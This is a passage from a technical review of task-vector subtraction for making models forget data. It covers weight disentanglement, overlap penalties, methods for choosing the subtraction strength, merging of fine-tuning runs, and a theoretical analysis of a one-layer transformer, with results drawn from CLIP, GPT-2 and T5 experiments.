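ξ(c₁, c₂) = share of task 1 inputs whose label differs between θ + c₁τ₁ and θ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂
+ share of task 2 inputs whose label differs between θ + c₂τ₂ and θ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂.

If the traffic-sign vector changes the label of 5 in 100 digits, and the digit vector changes the label of 10 in 100 traffic signs, this disentanglement error is 0.15. For a single subtraction, c₁ is −λ and c₂ is 0, so the first share is 0 and the error is the fraction of the second task's inputs whose label changes when the first task's vector is subtracted. This fraction includes labels that change from wrong to right, so it can be larger than the drop in accuracy.

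Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped the error for several pairs of tasks, using coefficients from −3 to 3. In the smallest CLIP model, the error was low close to the original weights and rose when both coefficients went above 1. The linear version had a much wider region of low error, which fits its better results at forgetting. Larger models also had wider regions. The researchers suggest that each weight in a larger model needs to move less to fit the new examples, so the model stays closer to the tangent space. This may partly explain why subtraction worked better in the larger GPT-2 models.

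Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining, the long first round of training on general data. When fine-tuned from random weights on each of the eight tasks separately, the smallest model averaged 48.5 percent accuracy. Adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3 percent. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to produce disentanglement. This experiment tested addition rather than subtraction, but the error maps for randomly initialised models also showed poor disentanglement.

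### Does the vector overlap with retained material?

Ilharco and colleagues offered some early evidence by comparing the task vectors with one another. They used the cosine similarity,

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = τ_A·τ_B / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖),

where ‖τ‖ is the length of a vector. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal ones) and −1 for opposites. Most pairs of the eight CLIP tasks had similarities close to zero. The largest similarities were between related tasks. Handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs formed one such group, since reading a speed limit involves reading digits, and two collections of satellite images formed another. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that near-orthogonality is what lets people combine vectors with little interference.

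A cosine near zero between two task vectors is weak evidence that subtracting one will spare other abilities. In a space with 100 million dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so even unrelated vectors should have a cosine near zero. A vector can also be orthogonal to every task vector and still do harm. The random vector that Ilharco and colleagues used as a control must have been nearly orthogonal to all of the task vectors, but it lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy as much as they did.

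There is also a gap in the logic. The formula at the start of this section depends on the overlap between a task vector and the gradients of individual retained inputs. The cosine compares two task vectors, and each of those is a total over many inputs, in which contributions can cancel. Take the two-weight model again, and suppose the retained task has two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −2). Fine-tuning raises the output for the first and lowers it for the second, with the result

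0.2 × (1, 1) − 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.1, 0.4).

This vector is exactly orthogonal to (0.4, −0.1), the one to be subtracted, but subtracting (0.4, −0.1) at λ = 1 still changes both retained answers. It lowers the output for (1, 1) by 0.3 and the output for (1, −2) by 0.6. Much of what a model should retain also has no task vector, because nobody has fine-tuned the model on it.

A better test looks at the gradients. In the tangent space, a task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples used for fine-tuning, so its overlap with a retained input x is

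τ·∇f(x) = b₁ ∇f(x₁)·∇f(x) + b₂ ∇f(x₂)·∇f(x) + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the forget examples and the b's are their weights in the sum. Subtraction spares x if its gradient is orthogonal to those of the forget examples, or if the terms happen to cancel. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed these products for CLIP with satellite images as the fine-tuning task and cars as the control. They broke the table of products down into its basic patterns and found that the patterns the model used for satellite images were much stronger on satellite images than on cars. In a randomly initialised model the separation was considerably poorer. This supports the overlap premise directly, though only for a few pairs of image tasks that have little in common.

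### An account based on features

Other researchers look for the explanation in the network's features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of in its output. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on different tasks. At every layer they examined, the averaged model's features were close to the average of the two models' features, a property they call cross-task linearity.

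Applied to a model with a task vector added and the same model with it subtracted, the property gives an account of forgetting. The original weights lie halfway between the two, so the original features should be roughly the average of theirs. Writing F for the features at some layer and rearranging,

F(θ − λτ) ≈ F(θ) − [F(θ + λτ) − F(θ)].

The term in square brackets is what fine-tuning added to the features, so subtracting the vector from the weights takes the same amount away from the features. This argument compares three real networks and doesn't use gradients, unlike the tangent-space argument. In the two-layer example above, adding the vector gives an output of 2.66 and subtracting it gives 1.26. The average is 1.96, close to the original output of 2.

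Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the change in features was enough to cause the forgetting. They ran the original ViT-L/14 up to its nineteenth block, subtracted the bracketed term from the features there, and fed the result through the rest of the original network. As λ rose, accuracy on the target task dropped sharply, while accuracy on the pretraining task barely changed. They saw a similar effect when they instead inserted features from a model whose weights had the vector subtracted.

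They also derived a limit on the error. For a model with a single output, if H is the largest curvature of the output and a is the share of the first model in the average, the gap between the averaged model and the average of the outputs is at most

½ a(1 − a) H ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

plus smaller terms. With equal steps of λτ in both directions, this becomes ½ H λ² ‖τ‖², so doubling λ quadruples the possible error. On this account too, subtraction is most predictable with short vectors and modest strengths.

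Cross-task linearity doesn't explain why the bracketed term should be small for retained inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that, given a further assumption, the property lets the model's output be written as a sum with one term per task, and they treat this as roughly equivalent to weight disentanglement. But selective forgetting needs the part of disentanglement that makes each term vanish on other tasks' inputs, and the terms in their sum need not do so. Their experiments on small image networks suggest the same limit. Longer pretraining and fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data both strengthened the property, but the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. If the property holds equally well for tasks that share a great deal and tasks that share nothing, it can't be what keeps the tasks separate.

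### Penalising the overlap during fine-tuning

A developer doesn't have to hope that the overlap is small. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, point out that making a model linear does not disentangle it, since the overlap also has to be zero. For two tasks A and B, they measure the overlap with a quantity called τJp (the J stands for Jacobian, the table of gradients for a model with several outputs):

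τJp = ½ ( ‖τ_A·∇f(x_B)‖² + ‖τ_B·∇f(x_A)‖² ),

averaged over the inputs of each task. In the linear version of the smallest CLIP model, it was 4.1 for cars and handwritten digits and 10.1 for the two satellite collections. Across all 28 pairs of the eight tasks, pairs with a lower τJp kept more of their accuracy when the researchers added both vectors to one model. The correlation was between −0.61 and −0.84, depending on the model.

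Their remedy is to add the overlap to the loss while making the vector. With θ₀ for the starting weights and ρ for the weight of the penalty, fine-tuning minimises

ordinary loss + ρ × (sum over the other tasks of ‖(θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)‖²).

Here θ − θ₀ is the current task vector, and x is an input from a task to be protected. Computing the penalty requires inputs from those tasks but not their correct answers. To save computation, Yoshida and colleagues penalise one protected task per training step and rotate through the list. The penalty cut τJp from 4.1 to 0.7 for cars and digits, and from 10.1 to 1.7 for the satellite collections.

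The penalty also made subtraction more selective. With ViT-L/14, tangent-space fine-tuning alone left 8.3 percent accuracy on the target tasks and 72.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 3.7 and 73.0 percent when the penalty was added. In the two smaller models, the penalty lowered target accuracy from 11.8 to 6.7 percent and from 8.8 to 4.7 percent, again with slightly better results on ImageNet. These are the best CLIP results in this section, but the method still requires the extra computation of running the linear version. Because ImageNet was the only control, the results also provide little evidence about abilities for which a developer has supplied no inputs.

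Even with a nearly ideal vector, one must still choose how much of it to subtract. Subtracting the penalised vector at λ = 1 lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 77.3 to 75.1 percent, but left 15.1 percent accuracy on the target tasks. In a linear model with no overlap, subtraction could never harm the retained tasks, so the best λ for forgetting would be infinite. When some overlap remained, Yoshida and colleagues found no theoretical optimum and had to search for a value.

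A developer may no longer have the retained data. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) deals with this by rewriting the penalty so that the data enter it only through one matrix. If J(x) is the Jacobian for input x, the average of ‖J(x)τ‖² over the retained inputs equals

τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x).

Someone who has the data can compute G once and share it, so fine-tuning needs no further access to the data. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. The method therefore approximates it with much smaller matrices.

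### OrthoReg and separate features

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that weight disentanglement describes the desired result without explaining it. They propose that it occurs because a good model uses different internal features for different tasks. Each column of a weight matrix corresponds to one feature. The gradient for a column is zero on retained inputs if the retained task doesn't use that feature, and the task vector is zero in that column if the forgotten task doesn't use it, because fine-tuning leaves the column unchanged. When no feature serves both tasks, every column therefore contributes zero to the overlap, and disentanglement follows in the linear approximation.

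They acknowledge that the guarantee fails when tasks share features, as real tasks often do. A shared column has a non-zero gradient and a non-zero change, so their product usually isn't zero. They also prove that complete separation would make the columns for different tasks orthogonal, and find that the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model cluster tightly around 90 degrees. They treat this as a sign of separate features, not as a direct cause of disentanglement. The evidence is fairly weak, since random columns with many entries would also be nearly orthogonal.

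Their method, OrthoReg, makes the changes to the weights orthogonal. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), the training loss gains a penalty of

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖² for each layer,

where the double bars mean squaring every entry and adding them up. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to one another and each has length 1. It needs no data from other tasks and no Jacobian, and the edited model remains an ordinary network.

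It is less obvious why orthogonal columns within one task's vector should protect another task. The proof replaces the overlap τ·∇f(x) with the angle between the two task vectors, on the grounds that a typical gradient points roughly along its own task's vector. According to the proof, the penalty limits the vector's length and tends to push vectors for different tasks towards right angles. CLIP vectors did become more orthogonal with the penalty. But subtraction can still interfere with the other task because gradients point only roughly along their task's vector, as in the example with the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −2).

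The table shows the effect on forgetting in ViT-L/14, which originally had 64.5 percent accuracy on the target tasks and 77.4 percent on ImageNet. Attention-only fine-tuning changes only the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the input.

| Fine-tuning method | Target accuracy, without → with OrthoReg | ImageNet accuracy, without → with OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|
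| Ordinary | 18.09% → 16.33% | 74.39% → 75.39% |
| Tangent space | 8.36% → 8.36% | 74.39% → 74.87% |
| Attention only | 24.85% → 14.67% | 76.42% → 75.40% |
| LoRA on attention | 22.17% → 13.94% | 75.81% → 74.45% |

OrthoReg's largest gain, 10.18 points with attention-only fine-tuning, came where plain subtraction had forgotten the least, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.02 points. Some of this gain may reflect the choice of λ. Plain subtraction kept ImageNet accuracy above the allowed minimum of about 73.6 percent, but the search stopped at λ = 1. A larger λ might have closed part of the gap. OrthoReg added almost nothing to forgetting with tangent-space fine-tuning in this model, and no other combination matched the 8.36 percent that tangent-space fine-tuning reached by itself. OrthoReg is mainly appealing because it improves ordinary vectors with little extra computation. Liu and colleagues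 tested it only on CLIP.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence for both premises comes from CLIP, and the checks on language models are fewer and more limited. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the disentanglement error of T5-Base, a small text model from Google, on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and answering questions. As with CLIP, the error was low in a region around the original weights. But these two tasks have little in common, while a question about a TOFU author to be forgotten may differ from a question about a retained author only in the name.

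Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, tested linearity in much larger models. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights on mathematics, coding and translation. Then they moved the weights part of the way from the original to the fine-tuned model and checked whether the output features moved by the same fraction. If the weights move 50 percent of the way and the features move 70 percent, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. They averaged such errors over many pairs of points on the line between the original and fine-tuned weights.

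The complete models were clearly not linear, but their individual layers, attention blocks and other submodules nearly were. Dai and colleagues gave each submodule the same inputs before and after its weights changed. In a complete model, each layer also receives altered inputs from the layer before, so small departures from linearity can build up. The test covered only points between the original and fine-tuned weights, while subtraction moves from the original weights in the opposite direction. Dai and colleagues also used their findings to merge models, not to make them forget.

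Yoshida and colleagues provide better evidence that interference occurs in language models and that a developer can reduce it. They added the vectors for four language tasks to T5-small. With tangent-space fine-tuning alone, the combined model kept only 61.3 percent of the single-task accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences. They suspect interference from the vector for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, since both tasks take a single sentence as input. With the τJp penalty, the combined model kept 98.5 percent.

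They also repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Small, with the same limit of 0.5 on the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3% | 29.4 |
| Ordinary vector subtracted | 1.1% | 29.7 |
| Tangent-space vector subtracted | 0.9% | 29.6 |
| Tangent-space vector with τJp penalty subtracted | 0.4% | 29.9 |

The order matches the CLIP results, but the numbers are small. In a sample of a thousand continuations, the size Ilharco and colleagues used, the original model would produce 13 toxic texts and the best edited one 4. The penalised vector also raised perplexity the most, by the full 0.5 that the rule allowed. Yoshida and colleagues leave larger language models to future work. The linear version's computing requirements would be a greater obstacle for those models.

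## Choosing how much to subtract

No formula gives the best strength λ for a real network in advance, so researchers find it by trying different values. Their choice depends on how much damage to other abilities they will accept and how they measure that damage.

### The usual search

Later studies of image classifiers generally follow the procedure of Ilharco and colleagues. They subtract the same vector at 21 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and evaluate each resulting model on held-out data. They then keep the highest λ at which the model retains at least 95 percent of its original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. For GPT-2, where the limit is on perplexity, Ilharco and colleagues tried 11 values in steps of 0.1.

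The researchers measure accuracy on the target task but don't use it to choose λ. They keep raising λ until accuracy on the control task falls to its limit, even if the model already does worse on the target task than a retrained model would. This helps explain why CLIP's accuracy on handwritten digits fell below chance. ImageNet accuracy was still 74.9 percent in that case, well above the minimum of about 71.7, so the search had probably reached λ = 1, its upper end.

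Some studies of language models use a fixed λ instead of searching for a good one. The MUSE benchmark fixed λ at 1, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) likewise fine-tunes the model until it overfits and subtracts the whole vector. When subtraction does badly in these studies, the cause may be a poor λ. The same λ can also produce edits of different sizes in different studies, because the size of the edit is λ times the length of the vector. For example, subtracting (0.4, −0.1) at λ = 0.5 gives the same model as subtracting (0.2, −0.05) at λ = 1.

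### What happens as the strength grows

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) sweep λ far beyond 1 on six image models that, like CLIP, match pictures to text labels. They use a variant of the task vector that they can transfer between models. They record how fine-tuning one model changes the similarity between each picture and each label, then solve for a matrix A that would produce the same change in a different model. To remove the task, they replace the second model's last weight matrix W with (I − λA)W, where I is the identity matrix, so λ scales A instead of a difference between two sets of weights.

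The table gives average accuracies over 160 combinations of four edited models, eight tasks and five source models for each. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of objects and animals.

| Strength λ | Removed task | CIFAR-100 (control) | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.25 | 46.2% | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.75 | 29.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
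| 1 | 25.4% | 71.9% | 63.1% |
| 1.25 | 22.1% | 69.1% | 59.2% |
| 1.5 | 19.4% | 66.0% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 58.9% | 47.0% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 34.2% | 21.6% |

At first the target drops steeply while the controls stay nearly flat. The first step, to λ = 0.25, lowers the target by 12.1 points and ImageNet by half a point. Past λ = 1, the target and both controls fall together. Going from 1 to 1.25 lowers the target by 3.3 points and ImageNet by 3.9, and going from 2 to 4 lowers the target by another eight points and each control by about 25. Park and Cho attribute this to the equation they solve for A, which has no term for what the model should keep, so nothing limits the damage once the task is mostly gone.

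The averages cover models with very different results. At λ = 1, OpenCLIP lost 27.6 points on the target and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while EVA-CLIP lost 38.2 and 8.1. A λ that suits one model can therefore do needless damage to another, and the best value also depends on how closely the target is related to the material the model should keep.

Ordinary task vectors seem to produce a curve that starts the same way. When Ilharco and colleagues varied λ for CLIP, target accuracy initially fell faster than ImageNet accuracy, whereas with a random vector the two fell at more similar rates. In GPT-2 Large, toxicity fell with little change in perplexity. Those searches stopped at λ = 1, so they don't show what happens at larger values. Park and Cho's operator has its turning point near 1, but there is no reason to expect the same value for a task vector of arbitrary length. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues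 report that the best coefficient for ordinary CLIP vectors is typically below 1.

### How the tolerance decides the result

The 95 percent limit is a convention. When Liu and colleagues relaxed it to 90 and then 80 percent, subtraction removed more of the target each time. Applying the usual rule to the averages in Park and Cho's sweep shows how much the limit can matter. Each entry below gives the largest λ in the sweep that meets the limit, and the target accuracy left at that λ.

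| Control accuracy to keep | ImageNet as the control | CIFAR-100 as the control |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the original | λ = 0.5, 36.2% left | λ = 0.75, 29.8% left |
| 90% of the original | λ = 0.75, 29.8% left | λ = 1, 25.4% left |
| 80% of the original | λ = 1.25, 22.1% left | λ = 1.5, 19.4% left |

With the same models and edit, a researcher could report 36 percent or 19 percent accuracy on the removed tasks. Results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same limit and control.

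The choice of control matters even more for ordinary task vectors. Park and Cho also subtracted these, at λ = 1, from the models that had produced them. Average accuracy on the removed task fell from 58.3 to 28.2 percent, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on ImageNet but by 13.4 on CIFAR-100. The edit would pass the 95 percent test on ImageNet but would fail even a 90 percent test on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning can also harm one control much more than the other. Training on traffic signs lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 30.8 points and ImageNet accuracy by 1.4. The CLIP experiments in earlier sections used only ImageNet as a control for subtraction, so they could easily have missed such losses.

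Park and Cho recommend using the smallest λ that achieves the desired forgetting, which is nearly the opposite of the usual rule. This avoids the last few points of forgetting, which do disproportionate harm to the model's other abilities. It also requires the developer to specify beforehand how much forgetting is enough, which the usual rule does not.

### The vector depends on the fine-tuning run

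Fine-tuning the same model on the same forget set produces different vectors if the training settings differ. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found that accuracy on the forget set after subtraction varied by up to 15 percentage points across settings in the smallest CLIP model. In their example with car models, settings that preserved more ImageNet accuracy tended to produce less forgetting.

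The learning rate is one likely cause. Ilharco and colleagues found that higher rates hurt edited models more than fine-tuned ones, though they tested this by adding vectors, not subtracting them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also associate better results with low rates and few training steps, which keep the model close to its original weights. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports that changing only the attention parts of CLIP gives low interference between tasks over a wider range of coefficients, so the exact value of λ should matter less.

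The random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples, seems to affect the outcome less. Park and Cho repeated some fine-tuning runs with three seeds, and accuracy on the removed task after their edit varied by only about a tenth of a point. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine similarity of just 0.14 to 0.24, but their effects on the similarities between pictures and labels had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97. Rather different weight changes can therefore have nearly the same effect on a model.

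### Merging the runs instead of choosing one

A developer could fine-tune the model many times, find the best λ for each vector and keep the best combination. Kim and colleagues combine the vectors instead. NegMerge looks at each entry across all the runs. If the entry has the same sign in every run, it takes the average, and otherwise it sets the entry to zero. In symbols, for n vectors τ₁ to τₙ,

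merged entry = (1/n) × (sum of that entry over all n vectors) if all the signs agree, and 0 if they don't.

| Entry in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Plain average | NegMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0 |

The developer then subtracts the merged vector as usual, with a single λ. The reasoning is that every run learns the same forget set, so changes that come from learning it should point the same way each time, while changes that come from the training settings should vary.

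For CLIP, Kim and colleagues made 30 vectors per task by varying the distortions applied to the training images. They combined three settings for the number of successive distortions with ten intensities. The table shows the average accuracy remaining on the eight target tasks after subtraction. For each model, ImageNet accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points across the three edits.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
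|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 55.5% | 65.2% |
| Best single vector of the 30 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Plain average of all 30 | 22.5% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| NegMerge | 20.8% | 19.2% | 17.3% |

NegMerge gave the lowest target accuracy in all three models, but it improved on the best single vector by less than three points. Accuracies with the best single vectors hardly differ from the 24.0, 21.3 and 19.0 percent that Ilharco and colleagues had obtained with one standard set of training settings. The 15-point spread therefore reflects the harm from bad settings more than the potential gain from a careful search.

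The settings still matter when vectors are merged. Kim and colleagues tried seven collections of runs, varying the learning rate and other settings as well as the distortions. NegMerge beat the best single vector within every collection, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. But its results ranged from 19.1 to 22.7 percent across collections, and the best single vector from one collection, at 21.2 percent, beat NegMerge in four of the others. Kim and colleagues advise leaving out runs with unreasonable settings because these runs add noise.

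Merging 30 runs keeps only 5 to 10 percent of the entries. This is partly because Kim and colleagues had frozen CLIP's attention layers, which made 47.55 percent of the entries zero from the start. Of the entries that training could change, about 10 to 18 percent are kept. If the signs were independent coin tosses, all 30 would agree for only about one entry in 540 million, so the agreement is clearly not due to chance.

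It is less clear that the surviving entries are specific to the forget set, because something that all the runs learn, such as a general format that the retained material also needs, would produce consistent signs too. Kim and colleagues tried subtracting only the discarded entries, whose signs conflicted. This lowered accuracy on car models from 59.6 to 40.2 percent. Subtracting the entries that agreed lowered it to 27.4 percent, and subtracting the plain average lowered it to 31.7 percent. ImageNet accuracy was almost equal in all three cases. The consistent entries are the better ones to subtract, but the conflicting ones also hold part of what the model learned about cars.

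Zeroing more entries doesn't always help. With cars, accuracy was 30.5 percent after merging 5 vectors, 26.0 percent after 15 and 27.4 percent after 30, so most of the benefit came from the first 15.

Merging the vectors reduces the search from 600 evaluations, for 20 values of λ on each of 30 vectors, to 20. The merging took 37 seconds on average. The developer doesn't need to store all 30 models, because the program can update a record of the agreed signs after each run. Kim and colleagues say the method adds no computation, assuming the developer would have trained all those models anyway to compare settings. A developer who would otherwise do only one run at sensible settings would have to train many more models.

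The NegMerge paper also compares the method with retraining a model without the unwanted data. A small network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories, and the goal was to remove a random tenth of the training pictures. A network retrained without those pictures still classifies them well, because the remaining pictures cover the same categories.

| Model | Accuracy on removed pictures | Accuracy on retained pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Membership inference score | Average gap |
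|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8% | 100% | 94.3% | 12.9 | 0 |
| Best single vector | 94.9% | 98.4% | 91.5% | 10.9 | 1.62 |
| NegMerge | 96.6% | 99.2% | 92.7% | 12.9 | 1.07 |

The last column averages the differences from the retrained model on the four measures. NegMerge was closer to the retrained model overall, although the single vector matched it better on the pictures to be forgotten. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the average gaps were 17.46 for NegMerge and 17.54 for the single vector, so neither came close to matching the retrained model.

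All of these results concern images, so they provide no evidence about text. Kim and colleagues expect the method to carry over to language models because it uses nothing specific to images, and Ren and colleagues include it in their survey of unlearning for language models.

### Learning the coefficients

A single λ scales the task vector equally in every layer. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, divide the vector into blocks of weights and learn a separate coefficient for each block. In the two-weight example, if each weight is its own block, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1 would subtract 80% of the first entry and 10% of the second, or (0.32, −0.01). Other methods set a strength for every individual weight from its gradients.

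Their method, DV-BASI, finds the coefficients by gradient descent, with the weights themselves held fixed. To make a model forget, it minimises

−(average loss on the target task) + (average loss on the control task).

The first term is the gradient ascent objective, which has no lower limit. This is less dangerous here because training can change only a few coefficients, the second term penalises damage to the control, and training stops after five passes over the data without improvement.

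DV-BASI repeats this in rounds. Each round takes the difference δ between the current weights and the original ones, learns new coefficients for the blocks of δ, and adds the scaled blocks to the current weights. If half of a block's vector has been subtracted so far, and the next round learns a coefficient of 0.4 for that block, the total subtracted becomes 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 of the vector. The rounds after the first therefore only rescale each block, and one round with the right coefficients could reach the same weights. Any gain from repetition must come from helping the search escape places where it had stalled, which is the purpose Wang and colleagues describe.

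The DV-BASI experiments started from models edited with aTLAS, an earlier method that also learns coefficients for blocks. In ViT-B/32, plain subtraction left 24.0 percent accuracy on the target tasks, aTLAS left 19.4 percent, and adding DV-BASI left 10.7 percent. In ViT-L/14, the figures were 19.0, 17.8 and 12.6 percent. Every model kept at least 95 percent of its ImageNet accuracy.

These gains are larger than NegMerge's, but the method uses more information. It trains its coefficients on labelled examples from both the target task and the control task, which is again ImageNet. A test on ImageNet therefore mainly shows that the model kept what the coefficients were trained to keep, and is weaker evidence about other abilities. Wang and colleagues also decided when to stop training based on performance on what they call the "validation/test set". If that set is the pictures used for the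 final scores, those scores are somewhat too favourable.

*Unmerge* (2026) learns the vector itself. It starts from a model trained on both the forget and retain sets, and searches for a vector that, when subtracted, leaves activations like those of a model trained only on the retain set. This avoids fine-tuning a separate model on the forget set, but it too needs retained data.

### What tuning requires

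A developer nearly always has the forget set, since someone has asked for its removal. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods on language models, treats repeated testing on that set as legitimate. In ordinary machine learning, tuning on the test data gives a false impression of how a model will do on new data, but here the aim is to remove that specific data. The framework leaves its privacy scores out of tuning because computing them requires a retrained model, which developers normally don't have.

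Without a retrained model for comparison, it is hard to know how much to subtract. Removing a whole category from an image classifier is the easy case, because a retrained model would never predict that category. *UnAct* (2026) chose its settings by comparison with a retrained model, but it also describes how to choose them without one, by bringing accuracy on the removed category to zero while keeping accuracy on the rest as high as possible. When the removed data is a random part of the training set, accuracy on new examples gives a rough target for accuracy on the removed ones. Kim and colleagues removed random pictures in six settings, and in five of them the retrained model's accuracy on the removed pictures was within one point of its accuracy on new ones. In the sixth, which used photographs of bird species, its accuracy on the removed pictures was 18 points lower than on new ones.

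Measuring the damage always requires retained data. The rule in *UnAct* requires labelled examples of the other categories. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) tunes several other unlearning methods for image classifiers. It considers only settings that keep accuracy above 90 percent on retained data overall and above 70 percent on retained examples from the affected category, then picks those with the lowest accuracy on the forget set. The 70 percent threshold matters because the overall average can hide large losses on data similar to the forgotten material. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) tunes on a validation set separate from both the training data and the final test data.

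Settings tuned on one dataset may not work on another. *UnAct* reports that for two methods that weaken selected weights, the best value of one setting was more than five times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and settings tuned on one dataset failed badly on others.

NegMerge builds its vector from the forget set alone, but in the CLIP experiments Kim and colleagues still needed ImageNet to choose λ. Someone who has downloaded an open language model usually has no access to its original training data, and the company that trained it may have deleted the data. Either could test on public text instead, as Ilharco and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. But testing on only one substitute can miss damage elsewhere, just as the ImageNet results barely showed the 13-point loss on CIFAR-100.

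## How related material limits the subtraction

Subtracting a task vector at a given strength can preserve one ability the developer wants to keep but ruin another, depending on how each relates to the task being removed. Two tasks may rely on the same features, on different features, or on the same features in opposite ways. For example, someone might learn to judge whether things are ready. Judging strawberries and judging tomatoes are aligned tasks, because both fruits turn red when ripe. Judging whether a kettle has boiled is irrelevant to judging strawberries, because it depends on sound. If a charger's light stays red until the battery is full, judging whether the battery is ready contradicts the fruit tasks, because red means "not ready".

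In a small transformer that researchers have analysed mathematically, subtracting a task vector makes performance worse on related tasks, leaves it about the same on unrelated tasks, and may improve it on tasks that follow the opposite rule. Reversing the rule that red strawberries are ready would have similar effects. Judgements of tomatoes would get worse because red tomatoes are also ready, judgements of kettles would stay the same because their colour is irrelevant, and judgements of chargers might improve because a red light often means the battery is still charging.

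### A transformer with two tasks

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each token, an attention step computes a weighted average of all the tokens in the input, and a small two-layer network turns that average into a number. The model then takes the mean of these numbers. The sign of the mean determines its answer, which can only be yes or no.

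Every token is a unit vector. Each task has its own pattern μ, such as "red". Some tokens in an input equal μ, some equal its opposite −μ ("green"), and the rest are neutral, at right angles to both. The correct label y is +1 if the μ tokens outnumber the −μ tokens, and −1 if the reverse is true. For example, a picture with five red patches, two green and ten neutral has the label +1.

The task correlation α is the inner product of the two tasks' patterns:

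α = μ₁·μ₂.

α ranges from −1 to 1. With the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), α is 0.6 and the tasks are aligned. If the second pattern is (0, 1) instead, α is 0 and the tasks are irrelevant to each other. If it is (−0.6, 0.8), α is −0.6 and the tasks are contradictory. α compares features of the data, unlike the cosine similarity of two task vectors, which compares changes to the weights.

Li and colleagues fine-tune the same starting model separately on task 1, which it should keep, and task 2, which it should lose. They then combine the two task vectors as θ + τ₁ − λτ₂. They score the result with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × output), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and 1 when the output is zero. Subtraction succeeds if the loss on task 1 stays near zero while the loss on task 2 is at least some fixed amount. The theorem guarantees this in the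 following ranges.

| Relation | Strengths that provably work |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant (α = 0) | Any λ of zero or more |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | From p\|α\| up to C/α², where p is a small number and C is a constant |
| Aligned (0 < α < 1 − c, for some constant c) | No positive λ, only values from −c/2 to 0 |

In all three cases, the loss on task 1 is at most a small training error plus |λ|β, where β is a small number representing the interference left by imperfect fine-tuning. A very large λ therefore makes the guarantee useless even for irrelevant tasks. For aligned tasks, a λ of zero leaves τ₂ out, and a negative λ adds a little of it.

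The paper gives three conflicting versions of the range for contradictory tasks, and the proof in its appendix supports the one in the table. The upper limit falls as the contradiction gets stronger, from 100C when α is −0.1 to 4C when α is −0.5. Li and colleagues don't give a value for C, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a strength.

### Why the sign of the correlation matters

Fine-tuning the small transformer makes its attention step concentrate on tokens that carry the task's pattern, and makes many units in its two-layer network point along μ or −μ. Both changes also affect another task's tokens to the extent that the two tasks' patterns overlap.

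The two-layer network compares each averaged token with the pattern once, so its response to the other task is proportional to α. Attention compares tokens in pairs. Each member of the pair contributes a factor of α, and the effect is proportional to α². Leaving out smaller terms, subtracting τ₂ therefore has two effects on task 1 for an example with the label +1:

output ≈ 1 − λα,
attention score ≈ (1 − λα²) × its original value.

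| α, with λ = 1 | Output on the retained task | Attention score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (aligned) | 0.5 | 75% of original | 0.5 |
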